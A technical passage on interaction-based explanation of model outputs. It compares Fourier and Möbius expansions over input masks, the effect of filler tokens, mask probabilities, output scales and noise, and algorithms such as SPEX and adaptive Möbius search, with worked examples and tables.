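A set T that contains S contributes to the coefficient c_p(S) with one factor of p for each input in T that is not in S. This coefficient is also the alternating sum of outputs over the subsets of S, averaged over runs that keep each of the other inputs with probability p.

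In the majority of three inputs, each pair has the coefficient 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that an input is kept. When the third input is almost always masked, the majority is almost always the AND of the other two, so their coefficient is close to +1. When the third input is almost always kept, the majority is almost always the OR of the other two, and the coefficient is close to −1. At p = 1/2 the two cases cancel, which is why the Fourier expansion of the majority has no pair terms.

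The basis is orthogonal if the masks keep each input independently with the same probability p, strictly between 0 and 1. As with the parities, any two different sets have an input i that belongs to only one of them. The factor $m_i-p$ averages to zero and is independent of the other factors, so the product of the two basis functions also averages to zero. The mean square of the function for S is $(p(1-p))^{|S|}$. At p = 0 or p = 1, only one mask has nonzero probability and every non-constant basis function is zero on it, so the functions no longer form an orthogonal basis.

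### An AND at three mask probabilities

To expand an AND over a set K of k inputs, write each $m_i$ as $p+(m_i-p)$ and multiply out:

$$\prod_{i\in K}m_i=\sum_{S\subseteq K}p^{\,k-|S|}\prod_{i\in S}(m_i-p).$$

Each subset S therefore has the coefficient p^(k−|S|). For k = 4 the values are:

| Inputs in S | Number of such sets | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.6561 |
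| 1 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All 16 coefficients are nonzero at every p above zero. Most are tiny at p = 0.1, and all are of similar size at p = 0.9.

Coefficient sizes alone do not show how much each term matters, because the basis functions also differ in size. A term contributes variance equal to its squared coefficient times (p(1 − p))^|S|. For the AND of four inputs, the share of the variance in terms of order s equals the probability that a random mask drops exactly s of the four, given that it drops at least one. When each input is kept with probability p = 0.1, the four-way term has 66% of the variance and the single-input terms together have 0.4%. At p = 0.9, the single-input terms have 85% and the four-way term has 0.03%. A researcher who masks one word in ten would find that a strict four-way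 AND is almost additive, since few masks drop two of the four words at once.

Applying the same substitution to a parity of k inputs gives the coefficients (1 − 2p)^(k−|S|)(−2)^|S|. The coefficients of proper subsets are all zero only at p = 1/2. An OR reduces to a constant and one other term only at p = 1. So for two or more inputs, AND is sparse only at p = 0, parity only at p = 1/2, and OR only at p = 1.

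Small departures from these points can greatly change the exact count. At p = 0.45, the parity of four inputs has 16 nonzero terms instead of the one it has at p = 0.5, but the four-way term still accounts for 96% of the mean square.

### Functional ANOVA and its anchored version

Statisticians use the same expansions for functions of any inputs, including continuous ones. Given a probability distribution over the inputs, *functional ANOVA* (analysis of variance) splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each input and an interaction for each larger set. The term for a set S is the average output over all the other inputs, with the inputs in S held fixed, minus the terms for the smaller subsets of S. If the inputs are mask entries that equal 1 independently with probability p, this term is c_p(S) times the product of the factors $m_i-p$, so the family above is functional ANOVA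 for masks.

*Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) gives the property that makes the terms unique: each one averages to zero over any of its own inputs. The variance of f is therefore the sum of the variances of its terms.

The *anchored* version sets the other inputs to a fixed reference value, the anchor, instead of averaging over them. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces this version back to at least 1969, in work by Sobol'. An anchored term is zero if any of its inputs is at its anchor value, just as an AND is zero if the mask drops one of its inputs. Anchoring at the fully masked prompt gives the Möbius expansion, and anchoring at the intact prompt gives the coefficients J(S).

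An anchored decomposition is exact for every anchor, but the number of terms that matter depends on the anchor. *ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models* (2019) cites results favoring an anchor whose output is close to the mean output. This agrees with the earlier counts for masks. Under uniform masks, an AND of four inputs has a mean of 1/16, close to its output of 0 on the fully masked prompt. An OR of four has a mean of 15/16, close to its output of 1 on the intact prompt. A parity is always +1 or −1 and has a mean of 0, so no mask is a good anchor for it.

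### What replaces a masked input

The value function f depends on the researcher's choice of filler, so changing the filler changes f and its spectrum in every basis. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) lists the main options for text. The researcher can delete the word, which may leave an ungrammatical sentence, or replace it with a fixed token or a zero vector. Another option is to draw replacements at random and average the output, either ignoring the remaining words or drawing replacements that fit them.

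*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) compares three of these fillers: a fixed baseline, a draw from the data that ignores the kept inputs, and a draw conditional on the kept inputs. It proves that for all three, the Möbius coefficient of a set equals its functional ANOVA effect at the input under study. Averaging over resampled fillers and then taking the Möbius transform is therefore functional ANOVA, with the data distribution in place of a distribution of masks.

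Conditional fillers can introduce interactions that the model does not compute. Suppose a model adds two jointly normal numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, whose correlation is 0.8. In the example being explained, both equal 1. If the filler is the mean, the output is 0 with both masked, 1 with either one kept and 2 with both kept. The Möbius coefficients are then 1 for each input and 0 for the pair. If the filler is conditional, keeping one input gives an expected value of 0.8 for the other, so the output is 1.8. The coefficients become 1.8 for each input and −1.6 for the pair. The negative pair coefficient reflects strong redundancy in the data, not in the model's arithmetic.

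A poorly chosen fixed filler can also add terms. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use the function w(x − 2)(y − 3) at x = 3 and y = 4. With fillers of 2 for x and 3 for y, masking either input makes the product zero, so the only Möbius term is the pair, with weight w. If both fillers are 1, the outputs with neither input, only x, only y and both inputs present are 2w, −2w, −w and w. The Möbius coefficients are then 2w for the constant, −4w for x, −3w for y and 6w for the pair. They prove that if m′ of the fillers in such a product are wrong, one AND can become as many as 2^m′ terms. The algebra is the same as for p above, because a filler that doesn't set its factor to zero leaves a constant in it.

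They also measured how much of the original interactions each filler left in masked images, together with the new ones it introduced. Lower scores are better. On MNIST (handwritten digits), black pixels scored 1.17, the mean pixel 0.30 and blur 0.42. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they scored 0.66, 0.80 and 0.73, so the mean pixel was the best of the three on digits and the worst on photographs. Fillers trained for the purpose did best on both, with 0.22 and 0.12. But they define the best filler as the one that gives the simplest set of interactions, so some of the sparsity found under a trained filler comes from how the filler was selected.

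### Fillers for text

Models such as BERT learn to predict words hidden behind a special mask token, which makes that token a natural filler. The padding token, which extends short inputs to a common length, is another candidate. The output on an all-filler sequence is f(∅), the constant term of the Möbius expansion. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured this output in a language model for each token. At a length of 100 tokens, it was 0.07 for the mask token and 1.12 for the padding token. At a length of one, the two outputs were almost the same, 1.36 and 1.40.

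Two papers give conflicting reasons for avoiding the padding token. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* suggests that it may acquire a meaning because training updates it, while *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that it is untrained and so could lie arbitrarily close to some word. Both papers prefer the mask token.

This advice is hard to follow for the models behind most chatbots, which generate text one token at a time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models never learned to read any token as an absence of information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* nevertheless uses a mask token on large language models, claiming that it removes a word's meaning without out-of-distribution effects. That claim is plausible only for a model trained with such a token.

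There is some evidence that the filler matters less than this suggests. *SyntaxShap* (2024) removed unimportant tokens in two ways, by blocking attention to them and by replacing them with random tokens. For Mistral 7B, the faithfulness scores of the explanations hardly differed. For GPT-2, random tokens gave slightly worse scores, and the ranking of the explanation methods was the same under both fillers. But this experiment only compares explanation methods, and two fillers can produce the same ranking while giving value functions with very different numbers of interactions.

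### Errors that grow with the number of masked inputs

A filler can also push the output in a consistent direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly detects a brain tumour. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They report that this bias correlates strongly with the fraction of the input that is masked.

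A bias of this kind can produce many interactions. Suppose a model is additive, but the filler lowers its output by an amount proportional to r², where r is the number of masked inputs. Expanding r² gives a product for every pair of masked inputs, so with 100 inputs the filler adds 4,950 pair terms. If there are no higher-order interactions, all these pairs are maximal, so they appear in the Möbius basis, the Fourier basis and every basis between them.

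The mask probability determines how much of this bias enters the measurements. With 1,000 inputs, nearly every mask at p = 1/2 drops between 450 and 550 of them, while a mask at p = 0.95 drops about 50 and stays closer to the model's training text. But at p = 0.95 high-order interactions become almost undetectable, as with the AND of four inputs.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by applying a fitted matrix and offset to the model's class scores, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on intact ones. With a single correction, each new score is a weighted sum of the old scores plus a constant, so the correction can't create an interaction on a set that is missing from all the old expansions. But they recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, which makes the correction depend on the mask, so it can add or remove interactions.

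### Fillers for attention heads

When the masked inputs are parts of a network, the usual fillers are zero, the part's mean activation over a set of prompts, and its activation on another prompt (resampling). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resampled fillers delete only what varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt has the same grammar, these fillers preserve whatever the part contributes to grammar. The choice of prompts therefore affects what f measures.

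Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested published circuits with three fillers. Their score takes the average margin of the right answer over the wrong one when only the circuit runs normally, and compares it with the full model's margin. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than an empty one, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Circuit researchers also call this score faithfulness, but it compares a few masks rather than measuring R² over many. The first row below is the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers found by hand for the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small. The other two are circuits that the search method ACDC found in a small transformer that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

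| Circuit | Mean | Resampled | Learned constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name prediction, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Documentation, 129 connections | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Documentation, 52 connections | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |

The circuit of 52 connections scores better than the circuit of 129 when the filler is the mean, but worse when the filler is resampled values or learned constants. Whether 52 connections are enough for this task therefore depends on the filler.

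### Tokens, words, sentences and heads

Each entry of the mask controls one unit of the input, which can be larger than a word. When Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to a question-answering dataset, they masked whole sentences instead of words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, suggests treating a city and its state as one unit because the two are highly correlated.

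If we merge inputs into groups, each old term becomes exactly one new term. An AND becomes the AND over the groups it touches, and a parity becomes the parity over the groups in which it has an odd number of inputs, because inputs in the same group share a sign and cancel in pairs. When several old terms become the same new term, their coefficients add. Merging inputs therefore never increases the number of terms in either basis, but it can hide an interaction completely.

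In the invented table for the film review, suppose one mask entry controls both "never" and "fails". The output is 2 without them and 6 with them. The Möbius expansion has a constant of 2 and a single-unit term of −3 − 5 + 12 = 4. The Fourier expansion has a constant of 1 + 3 = 4 and a single-unit term of −1.5 − 0.5 = −2. Each expansion now has two terms instead of four, and one positive phrase replaces the two negative words that reversed each other.

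Splitting a unit can increase the number of terms. If a model recognises a name from any two of its three tokens, one word-level AND becomes a majority function of the three tokens, which has four Möbius terms and five Fourier terms.

The same rule relates attention heads to the connections between them, since replacing a head's output is the same as replacing the signal on all its outgoing connections. Miller and colleagues note that the name-prediction circuit was specified as a set of connections, but its discoverers tested it by masking whole heads. They describe six choices that define such an experiment, including which unit to mask and which filler to use, and find that seven earlier studies all used different combinations.

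### Logits, probabilities and decisions

Suppose a model's logit for "yes" is

$$-4+3a+3b,$$

where a and b are mask entries. The logit has no interaction. Each input adds 3 whether or not the other is present. To turn it into a probability, apply the function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). This gives 0.018 with both inputs masked, 0.269 with one kept and 0.881 with both kept. The Möbius coefficient of the pair is 0.881 − 2 × 0.269 + 0.018, or about 0.36, which is larger than the coefficient of 0.25 for each input alone.

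| Quantity read from the model | Neither, one, both kept | Each input | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4, −1, 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018, 0.269, 0.881 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Log-probability | −4.02, −1.31, −0.13 | 2.70 | −1.52 |
| Decision (1 if the probability exceeds one half) | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two inputs are independent on the logit scale, complementary on the probability scale and partly redundant on the log-probability scale. The decision is an AND of the two. If we change the constant from −4 to −2, each input still adds 3 to the logit, but the pair's coefficient on the probability scale becomes −0.36 and the decision becomes an OR. Switching between the Möbius and Fourier bases doesn't remove these interactions, because the pair is a maximal set.

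The choice of output scale changes the count more when there are more inputs. A logit that adds up the separate effects of ten inputs has at most 11 Möbius terms, while the corresponding probability generally has all 1,024.

Log probability is sometimes a simpler scale than the logit. Suppose an answer requires two independent steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9 if its document is present and 0.1 if not. The probability of a correct answer is 0.01, 0.09 or 0.81 with neither, one or both documents present. Each document multiplies this probability by nine, so the log probability is additive, while the logit has a pair coefficient of about 1.48.

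Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers who patch activations to use several measures, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. In their experience, most patching effects add up on the logit scale, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere. They did not measure how often effects add up, but their advice is a reason to look for an interaction on the logit scale before treating it as part of the model's computation. For generated text, SPEX uses the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens, and the Captum library uses the log-probability of the whole answer when the user supplies one. Both add log-probabilities across tokens, so a set can appear in the total even if it affects only one token of the answer.

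### What a sparsity claim has to state

For a real model, a count of terms also needs a tolerance. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) counts a Möbius coefficient as salient if its size is more than 0.15 times that of the largest. If we apply the same rule to the AND of four inputs at the three mask probabilities, the count also depends on whether we rescale the basis functions to a mean square of 1, as for the parities, or leave them as products of $m_i-p$.

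| Basis functions | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products of $m_i-p$ | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| Rescaled to a mean square of 1 | 5 | 16 | 5 |

The function and the tolerance are the same in all six cases, and the count ranges from 1 to 16. A claim that a model is sparse has a definite meaning only if it specifies seven things:

- the value function f, including the output scale
- the units that the mask keeps or drops
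- the filler
- the polarity, which also fixes the reference state of a Möbius expansion
- the distribution of masks over which the error is measured
- the basis, including how its functions are scaled
- the error tolerance and the error measure.

The table shows how three papers that report sparse interactions fill in this list.

| Condition | *SPEX*, film reviews | *Learning to Understand*, film reviews | *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* |
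|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | Logit of the positive class | Sentiment score | Advantage score of a board position |
| Units | Words | Words | Stones |
| Filler | Mask token | Words "masked or omitted" | Empty point on the board |
| Polarity | Definitions conflict | Kept = 1 | Kept = 1 |
| Masks | Uniform | Uniform | None needed for the threshold |
| Basis | Fourier | Möbius | Möbius |
| Tolerance | R² around the mean output | R² around zero | 0.15 of the largest coefficient |

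Go has the least arbitrary filler of the three, since empty points are a normal part of the game. But removing stones at random can still produce positions that no two players would reach, and the network's score for such a position may be weak evidence of how it evaluates real games.

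## Approximate sparsity and noise

A cutoff such as 0.15 times the largest coefficient sets a tolerance on the coefficients, but most claims about real models use a tolerance on the outputs. The *approximate sparsity* of f is the smallest number of terms needed to reproduce f within a stated error, so it depends on how we measure the error. R² averages the squared error over masks. Complexity theorists usually require the approximation to be close at every mask, typically within 1/3 for a function whose outputs are 0 and 1. An approximation can have a high R² and still be badly wrong at the unmasked prompt, which is the case we want to explain.

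### Dropping Fourier terms

Let g be any approximation of f, with Fourier coefficients G(S). Parseval's identity relates the average error to the coefficients:

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_m\big(f(m)-g(m)\big)^2=\sum_S\big(F(S)-G(S)\big)^2.$$

To prove it, expand f − g in parities and square the sum. Because the parities are orthonormal, only the squared coefficients remain.

If g is f with some Fourier terms deleted, its mean squared error is the sum of the squares of the deleted coefficients. The best approximation with s Fourier terms therefore keeps the s largest coefficients in absolute value, unchanged. In the invented review table, the squared Fourier coefficients are 2.25 for "never", 0.25 for "fails" and 9 for the pair, so the variance is 11.5. Deleting the "fails" term gives a mean squared error of 0.25 and an R² of 0.98. Deleting both single-word terms gives an error of 2.5 and an R² of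 0.78.

The Möbius basis has no such rule because its functions are not orthogonal. Deleting the pair term of 12 from the same table leaves an error of 12 on one mask in four, a mean squared error of 36. Refitting the other three coefficients reduces it to 9. Finding the best s ANDs therefore requires refitting the coefficients for each candidate set, and the ANDs with the largest original coefficients may not be the best ones to keep.

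### A large AND that R² barely registers

A ten-input AND is rarely on, so its mean square is only 2^(−10), or about 0.001. Suppose a model has 20 inputs. Ten of them each add 1 to the output separately, and the other ten together add 5 only if the mask keeps all of them. The separate effects have a total variance of 2.5, while the AND has a variance of 0.024. An approximation that leaves out the AND has an R² of 0.99, but on the unmasked prompt it gives 10 when the model outputs 15.

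In the Fourier basis, the AND has 1,024 terms of size 0.005, while the separate effects have ten terms of size 0.5. Any cutoff by size removes all 1,024 AND terms. Their squares sum to only 0.024, but on the unmasked prompt they all have the same sign, so they add up to 5. The error at a single mask can be as large as the sum of the absolute values of the deleted coefficients, while the average error depends on their squares. For r deleted terms of equal size, the worst-case error can be √r times the root-mean-square error, a factor of 32 here.

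The result also depends on the mask distribution. On masks that keep each input with probability 0.95, the AND is on in 60% of runs, and the R² of the same approximation falls from 0.99 to about −1.3. A negative R² means that always predicting the mean output would have been better.

In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues estimate R² from 10,000 random masks per prompt. On average, about ten of these would switch on a ten-input AND. For a 20-input AND, the chance that any would is only about 1%. Their removal score is a better test here because it is computed by running the model on masks close to the intact prompt. In the example, masking any one of the ten AND inputs lowers the output by 5, but using the approximation to pick the mask would remove an input worth 1, giving a score of 0.07 when 0.33 was possible.

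When a short list of low-order terms reaches a high R², we should therefore be careful about concluding that models contain few large ANDs. A large AND could be present, and important for the prompt in question, without changing R² much.

### Approximating an AND with a few parities

If the error must be small at every mask, an approximation can't leave out the AND, but it still doesn't need all 2^k parities.

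At every mask, an AND over a set K of k inputs exactly equals the average of a signed parity over a random subset S of K, with all 2^k subsets equally likely. The sign is plus if S has an even number of inputs and minus if it has an odd number, so the signed parity is +1 if S contains an even number of masked inputs and −1 if it contains an odd number. If the mask keeps all of K, the signed parity is +1 for every S, so the average is 1. If the mask drops at least one input in K, +1 and −1 are equally likely, so the average is 0.

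Now average t such parities. On masks that keep all of K, the average is exactly 1. On any other mask, it is the average of t fair coin flips worth ±1, and the chance that it differs from 0 by more than e is at most 2·exp(−te²/2). There are only 2^k ways to mask the inputs in K. Once 2^(k+1)·exp(−te²/2) is below 1, some choice of the t parities must work for all of them at once. That happens when

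$$t>\frac{2\ln 2\,(k+1)}{e^2}\approx\frac{1.4\,(k+1)}{e^2}.$$

| Inputs in the AND | Exact Fourier terms | Enough for error 1/3 | Enough for error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 75 | 832 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 138 | 1,525 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 263 | 2,912 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 387 | 4,298 |

For five inputs, the exact expansion is shorter than the guarantee. For 20 inputs, 263 parities replace more than a million.

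The argument works because the absolute Fourier coefficients of an AND sum to 1. If they sum to L instead, we can draw each parity with probability proportional to the size of its coefficient, and the number needed grows by a factor of L². Chattopadhyay, Garg and Sherif state this as Grolmusz's theorem and apply it to functions that equal 1 on a union of 100n randomly chosen subspaces and 0 elsewhere. With high probability, such a function has an approximation with on the order of n³ parities. Any randomized procedure that computes it by querying one parity at a time needs on the order of n queries, and n queries are enough to read every input. A short approximate expansion therefore doesn't imply that a function can be computed with few parity queries.

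Worst-case error and mean squared error can rank approximations of an AND in opposite orders. The average of 138 random parities is within 1/3 of the ten-input AND at every mask, and exact on the unmasked prompt, but its mean squared error is about 0.007. Replacing the AND with zero gives a smaller mean squared error, 0.001, but is off by 1 on the unmasked prompt, the only mask where the AND is nonzero.

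The 138 parities would also make a poor explanation, because a second random draw would give an equally good list that shares only about 13% of its parities with the first.

### Approximation in the Möbius basis

For functions with outputs 0 and 1, approximation helps much less in the Möbius basis. Chattopadhyay, Dahiya and Lovett prove that

$$\log \mathrm{spar}(f)\ \le\ C\,\big(\log \widetilde{\mathrm{spar}}(f)\big)^2\log n,$$

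where spar(f) is the number of nonzero Möbius coefficients, the version with the tilde is the smallest number of ANDs whose weighted sum stays within 1/3 of f at every mask, and C is an unspecified constant. The function must be defined on all 2^n masks and take only the values 0 and 1. The theorem holds in each of the 2^n polarities. They prove a similar bound for the sum of the absolute coefficients.

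The proof randomly fixes some of the inputs so that f still has the highest possible degree in the free inputs, while any given AND has only a 2^(−t) chance of still depending on t or more of them. If an approximation had few ANDs, some way of fixing the inputs would leave it with low degree. This would contradict the fact that a function with outputs 0 and 1 has degree at most a constant times the square of the lowest degree that an approximation within 1/3 can have. The method fails for parities because fixing one input changes at most the parity's sign and leaves the parity over the free inputs, whereas fixing one input of an AND to "masked" makes the whole AND zero.

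The theorem compares logarithms, so it allows large savings in the number of terms. The OR of 100 inputs has 2^100 − 1 Möbius terms in the usual coding, about 10^30. A polynomial of degree 7 in the number of kept inputs stays within 1/3 of the OR at every mask and expands to about 17 billion ANDs. This reduces the number of terms by about 20 orders of magnitude, but its base-2 logarithm only falls from 100 to 34. The guarantee is also weak at the sizes relevant to explainers. If C were 1, the theorem would not rule out a five-term approximation to a function of 100 inputs with a billion Möbius terms.

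The factor log n can't be removed completely. An example is the function that equals 1 if the mask drops at most one input, which has n + 1 Möbius terms. A simple check for this splits the inputs at random into two groups and tests whether the mask keeps all of at least one group. The check always succeeds if the mask drops at most one input, and it fails if two dropped inputs land in different groups. Chattopadhyay, Dahiya and Lovett combine two splits in each check and average on the order of log n checks, which gives an approximation with on the order of log n ANDs. With the loose constants in their proof, the approximation is shorter than the exact expansion only above about 17,000 inputs.

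Chattopadhyay, Dahiya and Lovett note that their proof extends to any class of functions that is closed under fixing inputs and in which a universal relationship links degree to approximate degree. Logits don't meet these conditions. For example, let f be $m_1$ plus 0.1 times the parity of 20 other inputs. It has degree 20 and more than a million Möbius terms, but $m_1$ alone is within 0.1 of it at every mask, so its approximate degree is 1. The theorem does apply to the model's decision, such as whether it answers "yes", because that is 0 or 1 under every mask.

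The theorem also does not limit approximations with a small average error. For example, the constant function 1 has a single term and approximates the OR of ten inputs with a mean squared error of about 0.001.

### Noise in each basis

So far each run has returned the exact value of f. In practice the measured output may vary between runs, for example if the researcher scores sampled answers. Suppose every run has independent noise with standard deviation 0.1.

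A Möbius coefficient of order k is a sum of 2^k outputs with signs of +1 or −1. If each output has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variances add, so the coefficient's standard deviation is 0.1 × 2^(k/2). That is 0.14 for one input, 0.28 for three, 0.57 for five and 3.2 for ten. Averaging repeated runs to reduce the last figure to 0.1 would require running each of the 1,024 masks 1,024 times. Errors that aren't independent can make the coefficient even less accurate. If every output is off by 0.1 and the signs of the errors match those in the alternating sum, the coefficient for ten inputs is off by 102.

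A Fourier coefficient is an average of the outputs, each multiplied by 1 or −1. With ten inputs and one run for each of the 1,024 masks, independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each output gives the coefficient a standard deviation of 0.1/32, or about 0.003. Even if every output is off by 0.1, the coefficient is off by at most 0.1.

For a maximal set, noise relative to signal is the same in the Fourier and Möbius bases. If the set has ten inputs, the Möbius coefficient and its noise are both 1,024 times their Fourier values. For an AND of weight 1, a researcher measures 1 ± 3.2 in the Möbius basis and 0.001 ± 0.003 in the Fourier basis, and neither measurement is precise enough to detect it. For a parity of weight 1, the measurements are 1,024 ± 3.2 and 1 ± 0.003, and both detect it easily.

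### Recovering in one basis and converting to the other

Kang and colleagues nevertheless argue in *SPEX* that an explainer should search in the Fourier basis, even if the user wants a list of ANDs. Their argument has four parts:

- The Fourier transform is orthonormal, so small errors in the outputs stay small in the coefficients.
- The Möbius transform is not orthogonal and can amplify small errors, which makes a direct search for ANDs impractical.
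- The outputs of real models have sparse Fourier expansions of low degree.
- Once we have a good Fourier approximation, we can compute its AND coefficients with the formula for I(S).

Parseval's identity confirms the claim about orthonormality. Kang and colleagues report that their earlier algorithm for the Möbius transform fails in practice because of noise. The earlier paper, *Learning to Understand*, proves that a version of the algorithm tolerates noise, but the proof assumes a different kind of noise. The algorithm first runs the model on a small, structured set of masks and takes the Möbius transform of the outputs. Each result can be an alternating sum of up to 2^b outputs, where b grows with the logarithm of the number of interactions. The proof adds independent noise of equal variance to these sums, with a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. With b = 9, the summing would already have increased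 any noise in the individual runs by a factor of up to 23. The proof also assumes that the interacting sets are random and that all nonzero coefficients have the same size.

Converting a Fourier approximation to Möbius coefficients can amplify its errors. The formula gives the exact ANDs of the approximation, but these can differ from the ANDs of the model. An error in the Fourier coefficient of T changes the Möbius coefficient of every subset S of T by 2^|S| times as much. An error of 0.01 in the Fourier coefficient of a pair therefore changes the pair's Möbius coefficient by 0.04. The same error becomes 0.32 for a five-way term and 10.24 for a ten-way term.

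Suppose the model's output is an AND of five words with weight 1. It has 32 Fourier coefficients of size 1/32. Suppose also that the search finds 31 of them exactly and misses only the one for all five words. The R² of the approximation is 0.97, and on the unmasked prompt it gives 0.97 instead of 1. After conversion, the list of ANDs looks like this:

| Inputs in the set | Number of sets | True Möbius coefficient | Converted coefficient |
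|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −0.0625 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.031 |

The only real interaction is missing, and 31 false ones appear in its place. The R² of 0.97 doesn't reveal this, because R² measures the accuracy of the approximation's outputs, which the conversion doesn't change.

The missing term in this example is also the one SPEX is most likely to miss. Noise can flip some of the signs that SPEX uses to identify a set. The basic decoder is guaranteed to succeed if the number of wrong signs plus the number of inputs in the set is at most a chosen limit. Kang and colleagues set this limit to five, which allows three wrong signs for a pair and none for a set of five. They add a second decoder that uses how clear each sign is and can sometimes recover sets beyond this limit.

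Searching in the Fourier basis does not reduce the noise in the Möbius coefficient of a single maximal set of order k. Suppose we have N runs, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1. If we divide them evenly among the 2^k masks in the set's alternating sum, the standard deviation is 2^k × 0.1/√N. If we instead average all N runs into a Fourier coefficient, the standard deviation due to noise is 0.1/√N, and converting to the Möbius coefficient multiplies it by 2^k, which gives the same result. However, the Fourier basis uses the same runs for every coefficient, while an alternating sum uses its runs only for one set and its subsets.

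This advantage is large when there are thousands of candidate sets. For 1,000 inputs, SPEX uses roughly 38,000 masks. If each estimate averaged over all of them, the noise in a converted coefficient would be about 0.016 at order five and 0.5 at order ten. So the argument holds for ANDs of two or three inputs, is risky at five if the search misses a term, and fails well before ten.

Kang and colleagues also compared the two bases without their search algorithm, by fitting all terms up to a given order with an ℓ1 penalty. They report that parities typically gave a higher R² than ANDs. Since R² is an average over uniformly random masks, for which the parities are orthogonal, this result supports using the Fourier basis to predict outputs, but it isn't evidence that the converted ANDs are correct.

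### Searching for ANDs directly

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, which shares three of *SPEX*'s seven authors, instead recommends searching for ANDs directly, because methods that work in the Fourier basis take time that grows at least as fast as 2^d for ANDs of d inputs.

They first explain why random masks don't work. If the masks keep each input with probability p, the cosine between an AND over d − 1 inputs and the AND that adds one more input is √p. Compressed sensing needs this cosine to be small, say 0.4, which requires p to be at most 0.16. But the two ANDs differ only on masks that keep the d − 1 shared inputs and drop the added one, which have probability p^(d−1)(1 − p). At p = 0.16, such a mask is expected about once in 1,800 runs for d = 5, and once in 17 million for d = 10. Raising p makes these masks more common, but it also raises the cosine above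 0.4.

The solution is to choose each mask based on earlier outputs. The search starts with the unmasked prompt, whose output is the sum of all Möbius coefficients. Masking a group of inputs then splits the coefficients into two branches. The new output is the sum of the coefficients whose sets avoid the group, and the drop in output is the sum of those whose sets overlap it. The search discards a branch if its sum is zero and otherwise splits it again with another group.

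For example, let $f = 3m_1m_2+2m_4$ with four inputs. The unmasked output is 5. Masking inputs 1 and 2 gives 2, so the sets that touch {1,2} sum to 3 and the others to 2. Masking input 3 as well still gives 2, and masking all four gives 0, so the only term among the others is {4}, with weight 2. To find the terms that touch {1,2}, we subtract the known term from each output. Masking input 1 alone then leaves 0, as does masking input 2 alone, so every remaining term contains both. Masking input 3 leaves 3, and so does masking inputs 3 and 4 together, so no remaining term contains either. The second term is therefore {1,2}, with weight 3. The search took eight runs instead of 16.

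With more inputs the saving is much larger. For s terms of order at most d, the number of runs this fully adaptive algorithm needs grows as s·d·log(n/d). Erginbas and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can improve on that growth by more than a factor of about log s. Each run depends on the one before, so the runs can't be done in parallel. A second algorithm uses about d times as many runs but groups them into rounds, and the number of rounds is on the order of d²·log n however many terms there are.

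The fully adaptive algorithm was tested on simulated queries to real hypergraphs, each returning a count of surviving edges. One group of hypergraphs came from digital circuits, with largest edges of 9 to 17 vertices, and another from metabolic networks, with largest edges of 75 to 331. A single edge of 75 vertices would need 2^75 Fourier terms, so no Fourier method could list them.

The guarantees require that all but s of the Möbius coefficients are exactly zero, that the outputs have no noise, and that no group of nonzero coefficients the tests can single out sums to zero. The search would discard such a group as empty. Edge counts satisfy all three conditions. Erginbas and colleagues list tolerance to noise as an open question, along with whether the third condition is necessary.

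Redundant inputs break the condition on cancelling groups. The OR of two inputs is $m_1+m_2-m_1m_2$. With input 2 unmasked, its output is 1 whether or not input 1 is masked, so the terms containing $m_1$ sum to zero. The search discards them and returns $f = m_2$, as if input 1 had no effect. Coding "masked" as 1 gives $1-\bar m_1\bar m_2$, whose two coefficients also sum to zero, so the search would stop after its first run. Adding a constant to the output before the search starts fixes the problem in this coding but not in the usual one.

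The condition on noise may be easier to relax, at least when the terms barely overlap. Suppose the only term is an AND of ten inputs among 100, with weight 1, and every run has noise of 0.1. Each test compares an output near 1 with an output near 0, so a cutoff of 0.5 would almost never misclassify one, and the search would find the set in a few dozen runs. Two more runs, one with all inputs kept and one with all masked, would measure the weight to within about 0.14. In the Fourier basis, each coefficient of the same AND is about 0.001, and averaging the noise down to a third of that would take more than 90,000 runs.

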